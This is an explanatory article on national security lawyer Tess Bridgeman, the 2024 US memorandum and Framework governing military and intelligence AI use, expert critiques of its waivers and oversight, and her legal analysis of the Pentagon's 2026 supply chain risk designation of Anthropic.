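# Tess Bridgeman on national security law and the US AI national security memorandum

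## Bridgeman's career and her work on AI at Just Security

Tess Bridgeman is a US national security lawyer and co-editor-in-chief of Just Security, an online forum for legal and policy analysis. She was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council (NSC) under President Obama. Presidents use the NSC to coordinate foreign, military and intelligence policy. Much of her work concerns war powers, the division of authority between the president and Congress over the use of force. She began working on artificial intelligence later, more often as an editor than as an author.

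The president sets most of the rules on AI in the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. President Biden issued the first comprehensive set in an October 2024 memorandum, which President Trump replaced with another in June 2026. In March 2026, Bridgeman published a legal analysis of the Pentagon's decision to label the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

### Career

Bridgeman earned a doctorate in international relations at Oxford and a law degree at New York University. According to her Just Security author page, *Tess Bridgeman*, she clerked for Judge Thomas L. Ambro of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit and worked at the Senate Judiciary Committee and the World Bank Inspection Panel. She then joined the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, which advises the Secretary of State on treaties and international law. Her first post there was in political-military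 affairs, where she worked on detention, litigation and the overlap between the law of armed conflict and human rights law. She later became special assistant to the Legal Adviser, who heads the office.

At the White House, she was both deputy legal adviser to the NSC and associate counsel to the president. The deputy legal adviser reviews proposals before they reach the president, brings together lawyers from the State, Defense and Justice Departments and the intelligence agencies, and tries to settle disagreements over what the law allows. According to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Tess Bridgeman*, her portfolio included the use of force, counterterrorism policy, sanctions, the United Nations, and the negotiation and oversight of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

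Bridgeman is a senior fellow and visiting scholar at the Reiss Center on Law and Security, a research centre at NYU's law school. There she created the War Powers Resolution Reporting Project, and the Reiss Center's *Project Team* credits her as its author and lead researcher. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending US forces into hostilities or on certain other deployments. The project collects and analyses those reports. Journalists still tend to ask her about war powers, and the Reiss Center's *In the Media* notes a *New Yorker* interview on reforming them after the 2026 midterm elections.

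### Memoranda, statutes and national security systems

A national security memorandum is a written directive in which the president sets national security policy and assigns tasks to agencies. Under Trump, the same instrument is called a "national security presidential memorandum". It takes the form of a letter to senior officials. Under Biden, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, begins with a list of addressees that includes the Vice President, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Under Trump, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has fifteen addressees, and its text opens with the words "By the authority vested in me".

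A statute must pass both houses of Congress, and it binds later presidents until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A memorandum needs only the president's signature. Agencies follow it because their heads answer to the president, but it cannot appropriate money or permit what a statute forbids, and outsiders ordinarily cannot sue to enforce it. The next president can withdraw it without anyone's approval. The Iran deal, which was part of Bridgeman's White House portfolio, was fragile for a similar reason. It was an executive commitment, not a Senate-approved treaty, and Trump ended US participation in 2018 by presidential memorandum.

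NSM-25 carried out Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In AGORA's archived copy, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, the first section refers to that order and directs the memorandum's guidance at government use of AI "especially in the context of national security systems".

Congress has defined that last term, in the federal law on information security (44 U.S.C. § 3552). A national security system is an information system, run by an agency or on its behalf, that meets at least one of these tests:

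- its function involves intelligence activities;
- its function involves cryptology related to national security;
- its function involves the command and control of military forces;
- its function involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission, which leaves out routine administrative systems such as payroll;
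- it handles information that an executive order or statute requires agencies to keep classified.

So the definition would cover software that picks out vehicles in drone footage for a targeting team, but normally not the software that pays the drone's crew. The boundary matters because the Office of Management and Budget's general AI guidance for federal agencies, including the Defense Department, does not cover national security systems. The public can also learn least about those systems.

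### AI coverage at Just Security

Just Security's AI archive goes back to 2020. Its early entries include five articles by Corin Stone in 2021 on the intelligence agencies' use of AI and a 2023 symposium on AI governance, which Brianna Rosen introduced. Rosen, a former NSC official who joined the forum in 2021, also compiles the archive with Clara Apt. The collection has grown quickly, and in November 2026 the forum's topic page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, listed 396 items, although some mention AI only in passing.

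On January 6, 2025, Bridgeman and Goodman (2025) made this coverage a formal initiative in *Announcing Just Security's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative*. Ryan Goodman, an NYU law professor, is the forum's other editor-in-chief. He and Bridgeman named Rosen the initiative's first director. It was to cover security, democracy, foreign policy and rights. They also promised a speaker series with Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government to bring together officials, company leaders and academics.

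The seminars followed within months. Early items under Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative* include remarks to the Oxford series by David Koh, Singapore's chief of cybersecurity. The initiative also includes podcasts, among them Rosen's conversations with Joshua Geltzer on Trump's AI strategy and with Jen Easterly on cybersecurity. Part of a separate series, "Governing the Quantum Revolution", dealt with the danger that quantum computers pose to the encryption of allied militaries.

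The larger body of writing from that period is Just Security's *Tech Policy under Trump 2.0 Series*, thirteen items published between December 2024 and July 2025, none of them by Bridgeman. Sam Winter-Levy wrote about chip export controls and assessed the administration's AI Action Plan, and he and Alasdair Phillips-Robins examined the chip deals with Gulf states. Janet Egan and Cole Salvador warned that, without proper oversight, an AI accident could cause a public backlash that could cripple the industry. Petra Molnar covered border technology, and Scott Singer covered the prospects for agreements with China. David Rubenstein argued that the Action Plan's approach would erode checks on presidential authority if courts let it stand. Apt and Rosen summarized the proposals that outside groups had sent to the White House.

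In September 2026 Just Security began its *Accountable Artificial Intelligence Series*, also listed on the site as "Filling the Accountability Gap in AI Governance". The series covers what should happen once the risks of AI have caused real harm. An article by Julie Owono on the need to fill that gap came out the same day. By then Rosen had been promoted. An October 2026 profile, Just Security's *Brianna Rosen*, lists her as executive editor of the forum and executive director of the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy. Just Security's *Masthead* for September 2026 listed a junior fellow for emerging technology and AI but no director of the initiative.

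Bridgeman helps decide what Just Security covers, but that is little evidence of her views on any given policy. The forum's *"In Focus" Syllabus Supplements* (2026), a reading list for law teachers, carries the usual notice that articles represent the views of their individual authors. Just Security has also published opposing views on, for example, whether the United States should restrict Chinese AI models.

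### The argument in Seoul

She made her clearest statement on how governments should handle military AI at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul on September 9 and 10, 2024. Delegates from more than 90 countries attended, and 61 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", whose principles include human responsibility for AI and compliance with the law of armed conflict. China and some thirty other governments declined. In Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), Rosen called the text the lowest common denominator of agreement.

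Bridgeman spoke on a panel about the next step, putting agreed principles into practice. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict hosted it jointly with the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs (ELAC, 2024). Rosen chaired, and the other speakers were Kenneth Payne of King's College London, Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Paul Lyons, a former US Navy captain at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The Carnegie Council published a video of the session, *Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

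Rosen's article quotes Bridgeman as saying that putting responsible AI principles into practice "can create efficiency, effectiveness, and legitimacy". It also quotes Bridgeman calling transparency "an enabler of trust" in AI systems and saying that such trust "can foster faster adoption" of them. Bridgeman is arguing that governance can speed up the adoption of AI, whereas military officials often see it as slowing them down. An official who cares mainly about keeping ahead of China could accept this argument.

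Lyons started from an opposing view but came close to that position. He told the panel that there is an innovation race and that the first mover will set the values, and he agreed with Bridgeman about trust. Payne was less hopeful. He said that it is easy for discussions of norms to reach points such as "the need for greater trust", but hard to get any further.

Payne's complaint also applies to Bridgeman's argument, at least in the short form Rosen quotes, because the argument depends so much on whose trust is at stake. A pilot or an analyst can learn to trust a system through classified testing, and allies can get what they need through confidential exchanges. The argument favours publishing anything only if adoption is affected by the trust of legislators, voters or the companies that supply the technology. A government can also move fast without that wider trust. Rosen points out that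 Israel was already using AI-enabled technology in Gaza and had endorsed neither the Blueprint nor the earlier international declarations. This is compatible with Bridgeman's claim that trust "can" speed adoption, but it suggests that a government in a hurry may not feel the need for it.

The obvious objection to transparency in this field is that secrecy protects operations. An adversary who learns what data a targeting system relies on, or where it tends to fail, can try to deceive it. Details of an intelligence tool may also expose the source behind it. Advocates of transparency usually reply that it need not extend to such details. *The UK's AI Principles*, a commentary on the British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy, argues that people who deal with a system should be able to engage with its outputs and risks, but that transparency does not require every detail where national security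 is at stake.

The published accounts of the panel record no reply by Bridgeman to the secrecy objection, but Rosen offered one. In her Carnegie Council article, she proposed that states publish their national strategies and policies on military AI, redact and declassify their procedures for using it in national security, compile case studies of responsible use, and work out shared interpretations of international law. On The Just Security Podcast's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), she added that governments could redact their classified legal reviews of AI systems and share them with allies. She said that some of her proposals had come up on the panel but didn't say who had raised them, so this report attributes them to her rather than to Bridgeman.

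Rosen's approach of separating the rules for using a system from how it works technically answers a good part of the objection. A government can say who must approve an AI-assisted strike without saying how the software finds the target. The war powers reports that Bridgeman's project collects show that something like this is workable, since presidents have sent Congress public reports on military action and put sensitive details in classified annexes. Bridgeman does not make this comparison herself. The harder problem is that the agency holding the secret also decides what to redact, and readers outside the government cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the agency.

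### What she has written on AI

Bridgeman has written few signed pieces on AI. The forum's archive lists two items under her name. Just Security's *Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI*, written with Rosen, is a short introduction to the Seoul videos and makes no argument. Her article of March 2, 2026 on the Anthropic designation is her only solo legal analysis in the field. It argues that the law behind the designation is a narrow procurement power and "not a sanctions authority". Her work on AI also includes the 2025 announcement with Goodman and her remarks in Seoul. By comparison, her author page, Just Security's *Tess Bridgeman*, listed 133 items in June 2026.

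She has published no signed analysis of the 2024 memorandum, the Framework of detailed rules on use that accompanied it, or NSPM-11. She also has no known comments on the three documents in podcasts, interviews or social media posts. Just Security published a collection of expert reactions within a day of the 2024 memorandum, but the piece carries the forum's byline, and the opinions in it belong to the contributors who signed them.

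## How the 2024 memorandum and its Framework governed AI

NSM-25, which President Biden signed on October 24, 2024, set three aims for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to have its security agencies use powerful AI with appropriate safeguards, and to keep working with allies on international rules for the technology. Much of the memorandum serves the first aim, with measures on visas for AI researchers, computing power, counterintelligence and the voluntary testing of new models. The rules on how agencies could use AI fall under the second aim. Most of them appeared in a companion document released the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

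### Why the detailed rules were separate

The memorandum set only the outline of the Framework. For instance, it required each agency to have a chief AI officer and a governance board, and it required guidance on prohibited uses, minimum safeguards for high-impact uses and a process for waiving those safeguards. The NSC Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main departments, approved the details and could change them later.

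The memorandum and its Framework were separated partly to make amendment easier, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, a speech he gave as Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2024) promised regular updates because new capabilities and legal questions might still emerge.

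Officials can also weaken such rules quickly. Neither document required the deputies to tell Congress if they shortened the list of prohibited uses or widened the grounds for waivers. In June 2026 the Trump White House rescinded NSM-25 together with its "associated guidance", so the Framework's separation from the memorandum did not help it last longer.

### What the Framework covered

The rules applied to the intelligence agencies, and to any other agency when it used AI as part of a national security system. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the NSC staff, was exempt. The Framework covered both new and existing AI systems, but only the functions that relied on AI. The drafters tried to stay as close as they could to M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance for other federal uses of AI.

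AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Basic research, controlled testing and the assessment of a product before purchase were also exempt. On the eve of the release, a reporter asked officials about the US military's use of Maven, an AI targeting system, in the Middle East. The officials pointed to the Framework, the directive and a non-binding international declaration, according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024).

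The Framework prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, disability, religion or similar characteristics;
- infer a person's emotional state, except for a "lawful and justified reason";
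- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration classification or entry to the United States;
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
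- remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Several of these rules are weaker than they look. The second and third cover only conduct that is already unlawful, and the rules on casualty estimates and intelligence reports allow the use once the agency meets a condition.

The next category, high-impact uses, was wider. It covered any use in which the AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety or related interests. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against that definition. The Framework presumed that a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of certain activities. These activities included real-time tracking by biometrics alone, labelling someone a suspected terrorist or insider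 threat, asylum decisions, work with sensitive nuclear or biological materials, and certain kinds of self-rewriting malware. Department heads could add categories but had to publish the unclassified parts of any additions.

### Safeguards, waivers and reports

Agencies had 180 days to begin applying minimum safeguards to high-impact uses of AI. The deadline was April 22, 2025, three months after Biden left office.

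An agency first had to complete a risk and impact assessment, in which it identified the AI's purpose, showed that the AI suited the task better than the alternatives, examined how it might fail and checked the quality of its data. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI. The agency then had to test the system in realistic conditions and, "to the extent practicable", have it evaluated by someone who had not been directly involved in developing it. It also had to look for factors that could cause unlawful discrimination, including large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Finally, it had to train operators, guard against excessive reliance on the output, make clear which humans were accountable, and keep monitoring the system after deployment.

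A chief AI officer could waive one or more of these safeguards for a particular system for up to a year, and could then renew the waiver. The officer first had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials" and make a written finding on one of three grounds:

- meeting the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- it would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations";
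- it would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

The last of these is a demanding standard, which the government also uses to classify information as Top Secret. But an officer needed only one ground, and the second left much to the officer's judgement. The officer could not delegate the power and had to review each waiver every year. The waiver clause did not cover the nine prohibitions.

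Most of the resulting information stayed inside the executive branch.

| Information | Who received it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Each waiver granted or revoked | Agency leadership immediately; the department head and the national security adviser within three days | Nothing required |
| Annual inventory of high-impact uses | The national security adviser | Nothing required |
| Scope, justification and evidence for all waivers | Recipients of the regular civil liberties reports under Public Law 110-53 | Whatever remained after protection of sources and methods |
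| Number of waivers, in total and currently active | Published annually | The figures |
| Annual report on AI oversight | At least the agency head | As much as classification and other law allowed |

Public Law 110-53, a 2007 statute, is the only route in the table that leads to Congress. It requires civil liberties officers to send their reports to congressional committees and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The Framework required those reports to cover waivers as well.

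### Example: an AI tool for the terrorism watchlist

The US terrorism watchlist shows how the rules would have worked. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people for it, and the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers, makes the final decision. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the usual test is whether the government knows or reasonably suspects that a person is involved in terrorism. A listing can keep someone off a plane, lead to extra searches at airports or prevent a permanent resident from becoming a citizen.

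Suppose the National Counterterrorism Center, an intelligence body, wants software to scan intelligence reports and score people for nomination to the terrorist watchlist. The center's database on suspected international terrorists is classified, so a tool built into it would almost certainly be part of a national security system and come under the Framework. The watchlist is unclassified, though sensitive. If the Threat Screening Center ran similar software on that list alone, OMB's guidance might apply instead, and an outsider would have trouble finding out which rules applied.

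The prohibitions would bar a version of the tool that picked people solely for their political posts, but a version that combined the posts with travel records could pass that particular test. The second version would still be high-impact, because the presumption expressly covers classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist to inform decisions about liberty, immigration or entry to the country. The center might try to avoid the high-impact label by using the software only to decide which files an analyst reads first. It would then have to argue that the reading order does not "significantly influence" who gets listed, which is doubtful if analysts never reach the files ranked last.

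As a high-impact use, the tool would need all the minimum safeguards, and the check on data would matter a lot. GAO examined 289 watchlist-related complaints that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents had made to a federal redress programme between December 2021 and September 2023. The government removed 88 of these people from the list and moved nine to a less restrictive category. Another 21 had never been on it and had been mistaken for someone who was. People who complain are not a random sample, so these figures don't give the list's error rate, but they show that software trained on past listings could learn from wrong or outdated records. Realistic testing would have to include people with similar names, because such names are a common cause of mistaken identity.

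If the center needed the tool before it could finish that testing, the responsible chief AI officer could waive the requirement for a year by finding that the delay would unacceptably impede critical operations. The national security adviser would learn of the waiver within three days, and Congress might eventually read the justification in a civil liberties report. The intelligence agencies would include the waiver in their combined annual total, which is public, but would not have to reveal that the tool existed.

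A person on the list would probably learn even less. Government policy is generally to neither confirm nor deny that someone is listed, although US citizens and residents barred from flying can ask for confirmation and, where possible, the reasons. The Framework did not add a requirement to notify people on the list. It did provide notice, and where practicable an appeal to a human, for federal employees, service members and people with job offers, so an official who lost a security clearance in an AI-assisted decision had better protection than a traveller flagged by similar software.

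### The experts' responses

On October 25, 2024, Just Security published responses to the memorandum from nine experts, not including Bridgeman. Ashley Deeks, Brianna Rosen and Brandon Pugh wrote as though the Framework had not yet been published, so readers can compare its text with what the three hoped for or feared.

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, held Bridgeman's old post as deputy legal adviser to the NSC in 2021 and 2022. She praised the memorandum's attention to legality and testing but pointed out that its reports went to the president or the national security adviser, never to Congress. She also wanted an NSC-led group of agencies to review high-impact operations, as reportedly happens with targeted killings and offensive cyber operations, and a high bar for agencies that sought to avoid such review. The Framework provides for no such review. The national security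 adviser received notice of a waiver but had no vote on it. Although the memorandum required no reports to Congress, the 2007 statute would have given committees some information on waivers, but not the inventory of high-impact uses.

Deeks's concern about Congress comes from her "double black box" argument. The outer box is government secrecy, which hides national security decisions from the public and often from officials in other agencies. The inner box is the AI system, because even its designers may be unable to explain how it gets from data to an answer. Deeks judges the combination by four "public law values": whether the government acts lawfully, whether it acts competently, whether it must justify its decisions, and whether anyone is accountable for them. Secrecy already makes all four harder to check, and opaque software makes the problem worse.

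Deeks's remedy is a statute modelled on the law for covert action, which she discussed with the host Alan Rozenshtein on a Lawfare podcast, *The Double Black Box* (2025), by Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja. The president would personally approve very high-risk uses of AI, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and would notify Congress. Rozenshtein objected that this would reveal how the government used AI but not how the systems reached their decisions. An official could tell a committee that a system had a low error rate and still not know why it had chosen a particular target. Deeks accepted much of this, but replied that officials who expect such questions have a reason to demand systems that can produce explanations, and that Congress could cut off money for a system until its accuracy improved. She also accepted that competition with China might keep Congress from acting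 at all.

Her proposal is narrower than the Framework in one respect, because she uses "high-risk AI" to mean mainly tools that can kill people or lead to their detention. Under her proposal, a watchlist tool that caused missed flights and visa refusals might not need the president's signature, even though the Framework would have presumed it to be high-impact.

Rosen objected that agencies would be "grading" their own homework on waivers, and called for a mandatory external oversight board. The Framework largely supports her objection. The chief AI officer had to promote AI within the agency, remove barriers to its use, oversee compliance with the rules and normally chair the governance board. The same officer could grant waivers and could also qualify as the independent evaluator of a system. The waiver process applied to any department that used AI in a national security system, though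 Rosen described it as one for the intelligence agencies.

Two civil liberties lawyers, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union, singled out the word "solely" in the Framework's first prohibition, since an agency can usually find another reason for watching a person. They are right about that clause, although the separate bans on unlawful discrimination and unlawful suppression of speech would cover some of the same conduct. Patel welcomed the duty to report on waivers but expected little from it, because earlier civil liberties reports had often been "sanitized". She added that the internal watchdogs at the Department of Homeland Security had repeatedly failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling.

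Both also criticised the lack of external oversight and favoured a role for PCLOB. As Toomey wrote, neither document mentions the board. It would still have received the civil liberties reports under the 2007 statute, but these would not have given it the power to inspect systems or block waivers. Toomey also complained that people harmed by an AI system would get neither notice nor redress, unlike those covered by OMB's guidance. As the watchlist example shows, this is accurate for everyone except federal personnel. Older channels such as the travel redress programme remained open, but the Framework did not require them to disclose that AI had played a part.

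Pugh, of the R Street Institute, warned instead that China would not respect American guardrails, and he wanted officials to keep reviewing the prohibited and high-impact categories so that they did not unduly limit useful applications. The prohibitions are little reason for concern, because they are qualified and weapons covered by Pentagon policy are exempt. The paperwork is a better reason, because agencies had to screen every use of AI and complete the full set of safeguards for many uses. Department heads also had express authority to add categories but not to remove those in the Framework.

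The remaining contributors looked at other parts of the policy:

- Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, found the Framework more promising than the memorandum and was encouraged that it prohibited anything at all.
- Thompson Chengeta, an international lawyer, wanted the United States to pursue binding treaties on military AI.
- Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, thought the memorandum too focused on the largest AI models and too little on helping developing countries build their own AI industries.
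- Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, counted sixteen uses of "democratic values" in a document whose purpose, he wrote, was to build AI into military, intelligence and police work.

### The drafters' case for internal controls

The administration defended its safeguards mainly as a way to move faster. "Uncertainty breeds caution," Sullivan told the officers at the National Defense University, and he compared the Framework to the early safety standards that let trains run at higher speeds. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, used the same comparison that December in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Bridgeman similarly claimed in Seoul that trust can speed up adoption. The CSIS guide supports the argument with the practical point that staff in a large bureaucracy may avoid a new tool for fear of breaking a rule they have never heard of.

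Officials also responded to doubts about the quality of internal review. On the White House press call, a reporter raised the tendency of commercial AI models to make things up. An official replied that agencies must accredit national security systems for their particular mission, that pilot projects would expose problems, and that a group of government lawyers was working on new legal questions as they arose. Internal reviewers also have advantages, since they hold the clearances and can examine a system before anyone relies on it. In DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an Atlantic Council commentary, some outside experts counted the unclassified reports and the role of civil liberties officials among the policy's strengths.

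The argument about speed justifies clear rules, but it is a much weaker reason to keep outsiders away. Analysts work faster when they know what the rules allow, and a report to Congress six months later would not slow them down. The drafters had a stronger argument against the prior review by several agencies that Deeks proposed, because it would take time.

External bodies have weaknesses too. In 2025 President Trump removed all but one of PCLOB's members, and the board still had only one member in April 2026, when Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported on its support for a disputed surveillance law. Formal authority over AI waivers would have done the board little good if it had no members left to use it. Deeks suggests a statutory duty to report to Congress, which would at least have required another act of Congress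 to repeal.

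## Bridgeman's analysis of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic

At least one national security power already comes with a reporting duty like the one Deeks proposes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain sensitive contracts because of "supply chain risk" if it explains the decision to congressional committees. In early 2026 the Pentagon used this little-known law against Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Bridgeman's article appeared on March 2, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the decision but before he formally made it.

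### The dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", broadly meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

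Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, most of which is undisputed. In autumn 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing all lawful uses. Hegseth made this general policy in an AI strategy on January 9, 2026. The strategy, which includes the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

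Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that he would designate the company a supply chain risk unless it accepted the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27. He also made a nearly opposite threat, to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

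The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out to their law firm's clients, in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, that neither post named a law. Anthropic expected a designation under Section 3252, and Bridgeman presumed the same.

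### Bridgeman's reading of Section 3252

In *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean*, Bridgeman argues that a designation would only let Hegseth exclude Anthropic from certain contracts for certain systems. She leaves his motives "for another day."

Bridgeman starts with the definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a covered system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or disrupt it. She thinks it highly unlikely that Anthropic fits this definition. Both sides had said that the talks failed over terms of use, and Hegseth wanted to keep Claude in military systems for months, which would make little sense if he suspected Anthropic of sabotage. She adds that such risks usually come from foreign intelligence services and that there was no public record of the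 Pentagon designating any company under this law.

Section 3252 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, uses the word "adversary" without defining it or adding "foreign". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for an earlier version of the law, which Lin quotes, refer to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", and the last phrase could include an American. Anthropic's nationality therefore doesn't settle whether it counts as an adversary, and Bridgeman doesn't claim that it does. Her better argument is that secretly tampering with a system is different from openly refusing a contract term.

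Bridgeman then turns to the Secretary's powers. The statute allows him to:

- exclude a company that fails to meet qualification standards for reducing supply chain risk;
- exclude a company that fails to get an acceptable rating for supply chain risk when officials evaluate bids;
- refuse consent for a subcontract with a particular company, or direct a contractor to leave that company out.

Her summary is accurate, except that it omits the power to refuse consent. The statute is narrower than her article suggests in that the Secretary can act only in a "covered procurement", which is roughly a purchase whose specification, evaluation criteria or contract clauses already deal with supply chain risk. It is also stronger in that the Secretary may restrict disclosure of his reasons. If he does, nobody can contest the action through a bid protest, which is how companies usually challenge contract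 decisions.

The powers apply only to national security systems and to technology bought for inclusion in them. Bridgeman points out that routine administrative systems don't count, so the military could keep using a designated company's products on a human resources office's unclassified computers. She is right about that example, but her list of covered systems omits those that handle classified information. The exclusion for administrative systems applies only to the test for mission-critical systems, so a payroll database with classified records on undercover officers would still be a national security system.

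For contrast, Bridgeman points to Section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019. Part B of that section stops the government from doing business with companies that use telecommunications equipment from certain Chinese firms, such as Huawei, even if the equipment has nothing to do with their government work. She argues that Congress can write a law that reaches a contractor's whole business when it wants to. She overstates Section 889 a little, since it has exceptions and waivers and applies only where the equipment is a substantial or essential component of a system or a critical technology. But the comparison supports her even more than she claims, because Section 889 restricts what a contractor uses and does not stop it from selling to Huawei or investing in it. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have covered sales and investments too. Amazon and Google, for example,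 have invested in Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

Bridgeman concludes that Section 3252 covers procurement and does not authorize sanctions, by which she means cutting a company off from business in general. She says using it to win an argument about contract terms would be an abuse, and she asks Congress not to let Hegseth do so.

Bridgeman says little in her article about the statute's procedure, which became important later. The Secretary must first consult procurement or other relevant officials. He must then find in writing that the action is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also send the defence committees, and in some cases the intelligence committees, a notice that summarises the risk assessment and discusses the less intrusive measures he considered. Until December 2024 the statute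 also required a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Congress repealed that requirement, but the Pentagon kept it in its own regulations.

The notice gives the committees information but no vote, so Bridgeman's appeal depended on whether they chose to act on it. Hegseth sent six identical notices in early March. Lin found that none of them discussed less intrusive measures, and Congress did not ask for more information. This is a discouraging precedent for Deeks's proposal, which also relies on Congress to follow up on what it learns.

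### Example: one contractor and three uses of Claude

Suppose a defence contractor buys access to Claude, builds it into a weapon's targeting software, uses it to run its own payroll, and sells hospitals a scheduling product based on it.

| Use of Claude | Could the Pentagon stop it under Section 3252? | Did Hegseth's statement of February 27 forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting software in a weapon | Yes, if the purchase is a covered procurement | Yes |
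| The contractor's own payroll | No | Yes |
| Scheduling product for hospitals | No | Yes |

The case would be harder if the contractor's engineers used Claude to write code for the weapon, but the finished weapon did not contain Claude. The Pentagon's regulations cover technology that a contractor uses under a contract requiring it, or requiring its use "to a significant extent", but not equipment that the contractor acquires incidentally. A coding assistant could fall into either category. The question matters in practice because, as Lin notes, contractors use Claude to varying degrees to make products that they sell to the government.

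A contractor that had read Bridgeman's article would have known that it could keep its payroll tool and its hospital customers, but it might still have dropped Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban without any statute by declining to give future contracts to companies that ignored it.

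### The formal letters and the second law

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic was notified the next day. It was the first American company to receive the label, according to Quartz (2026). The Section 3252 letter was much narrower than his post. It concerned Anthropic's products in covered systems, and the government later told the court that the letter's legal effect was to exclude Anthropic from procurements involving national security systems.

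That is essentially Bridgeman's reading. Government lawyers also conceded that the ban on "any commercial activity" had no statutory basis and did not defend it. But Hegseth never withdrew the ban, and at a March hearing the government's counsel refused to agree to an order blocking it.

Bridgeman did not discuss the other law that Hegseth invoked, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The head of any executive agency can use this authority, which is codified in the U.S. Code under *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. The agency needs a joint recommendation from its chief acquisition and information officers, and must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond, with an exception for urgent national security interests. The act also applies beyond national security systems. Its definition of supply chain risk covers what "any person" might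 do, whereas Section 3252 refers to "an adversary", so Bridgeman's argument from the definition is much weaker against this act.

An early analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, did consider both laws and said that an exclusion under the 2018 act could extend to all federal contracts. It accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about supplier reliability but concluded that the designation went beyond what the law allowed. Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote the analysis, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March and later joined the company. Another Just Security article also argued that Hegseth had exceeded both laws.

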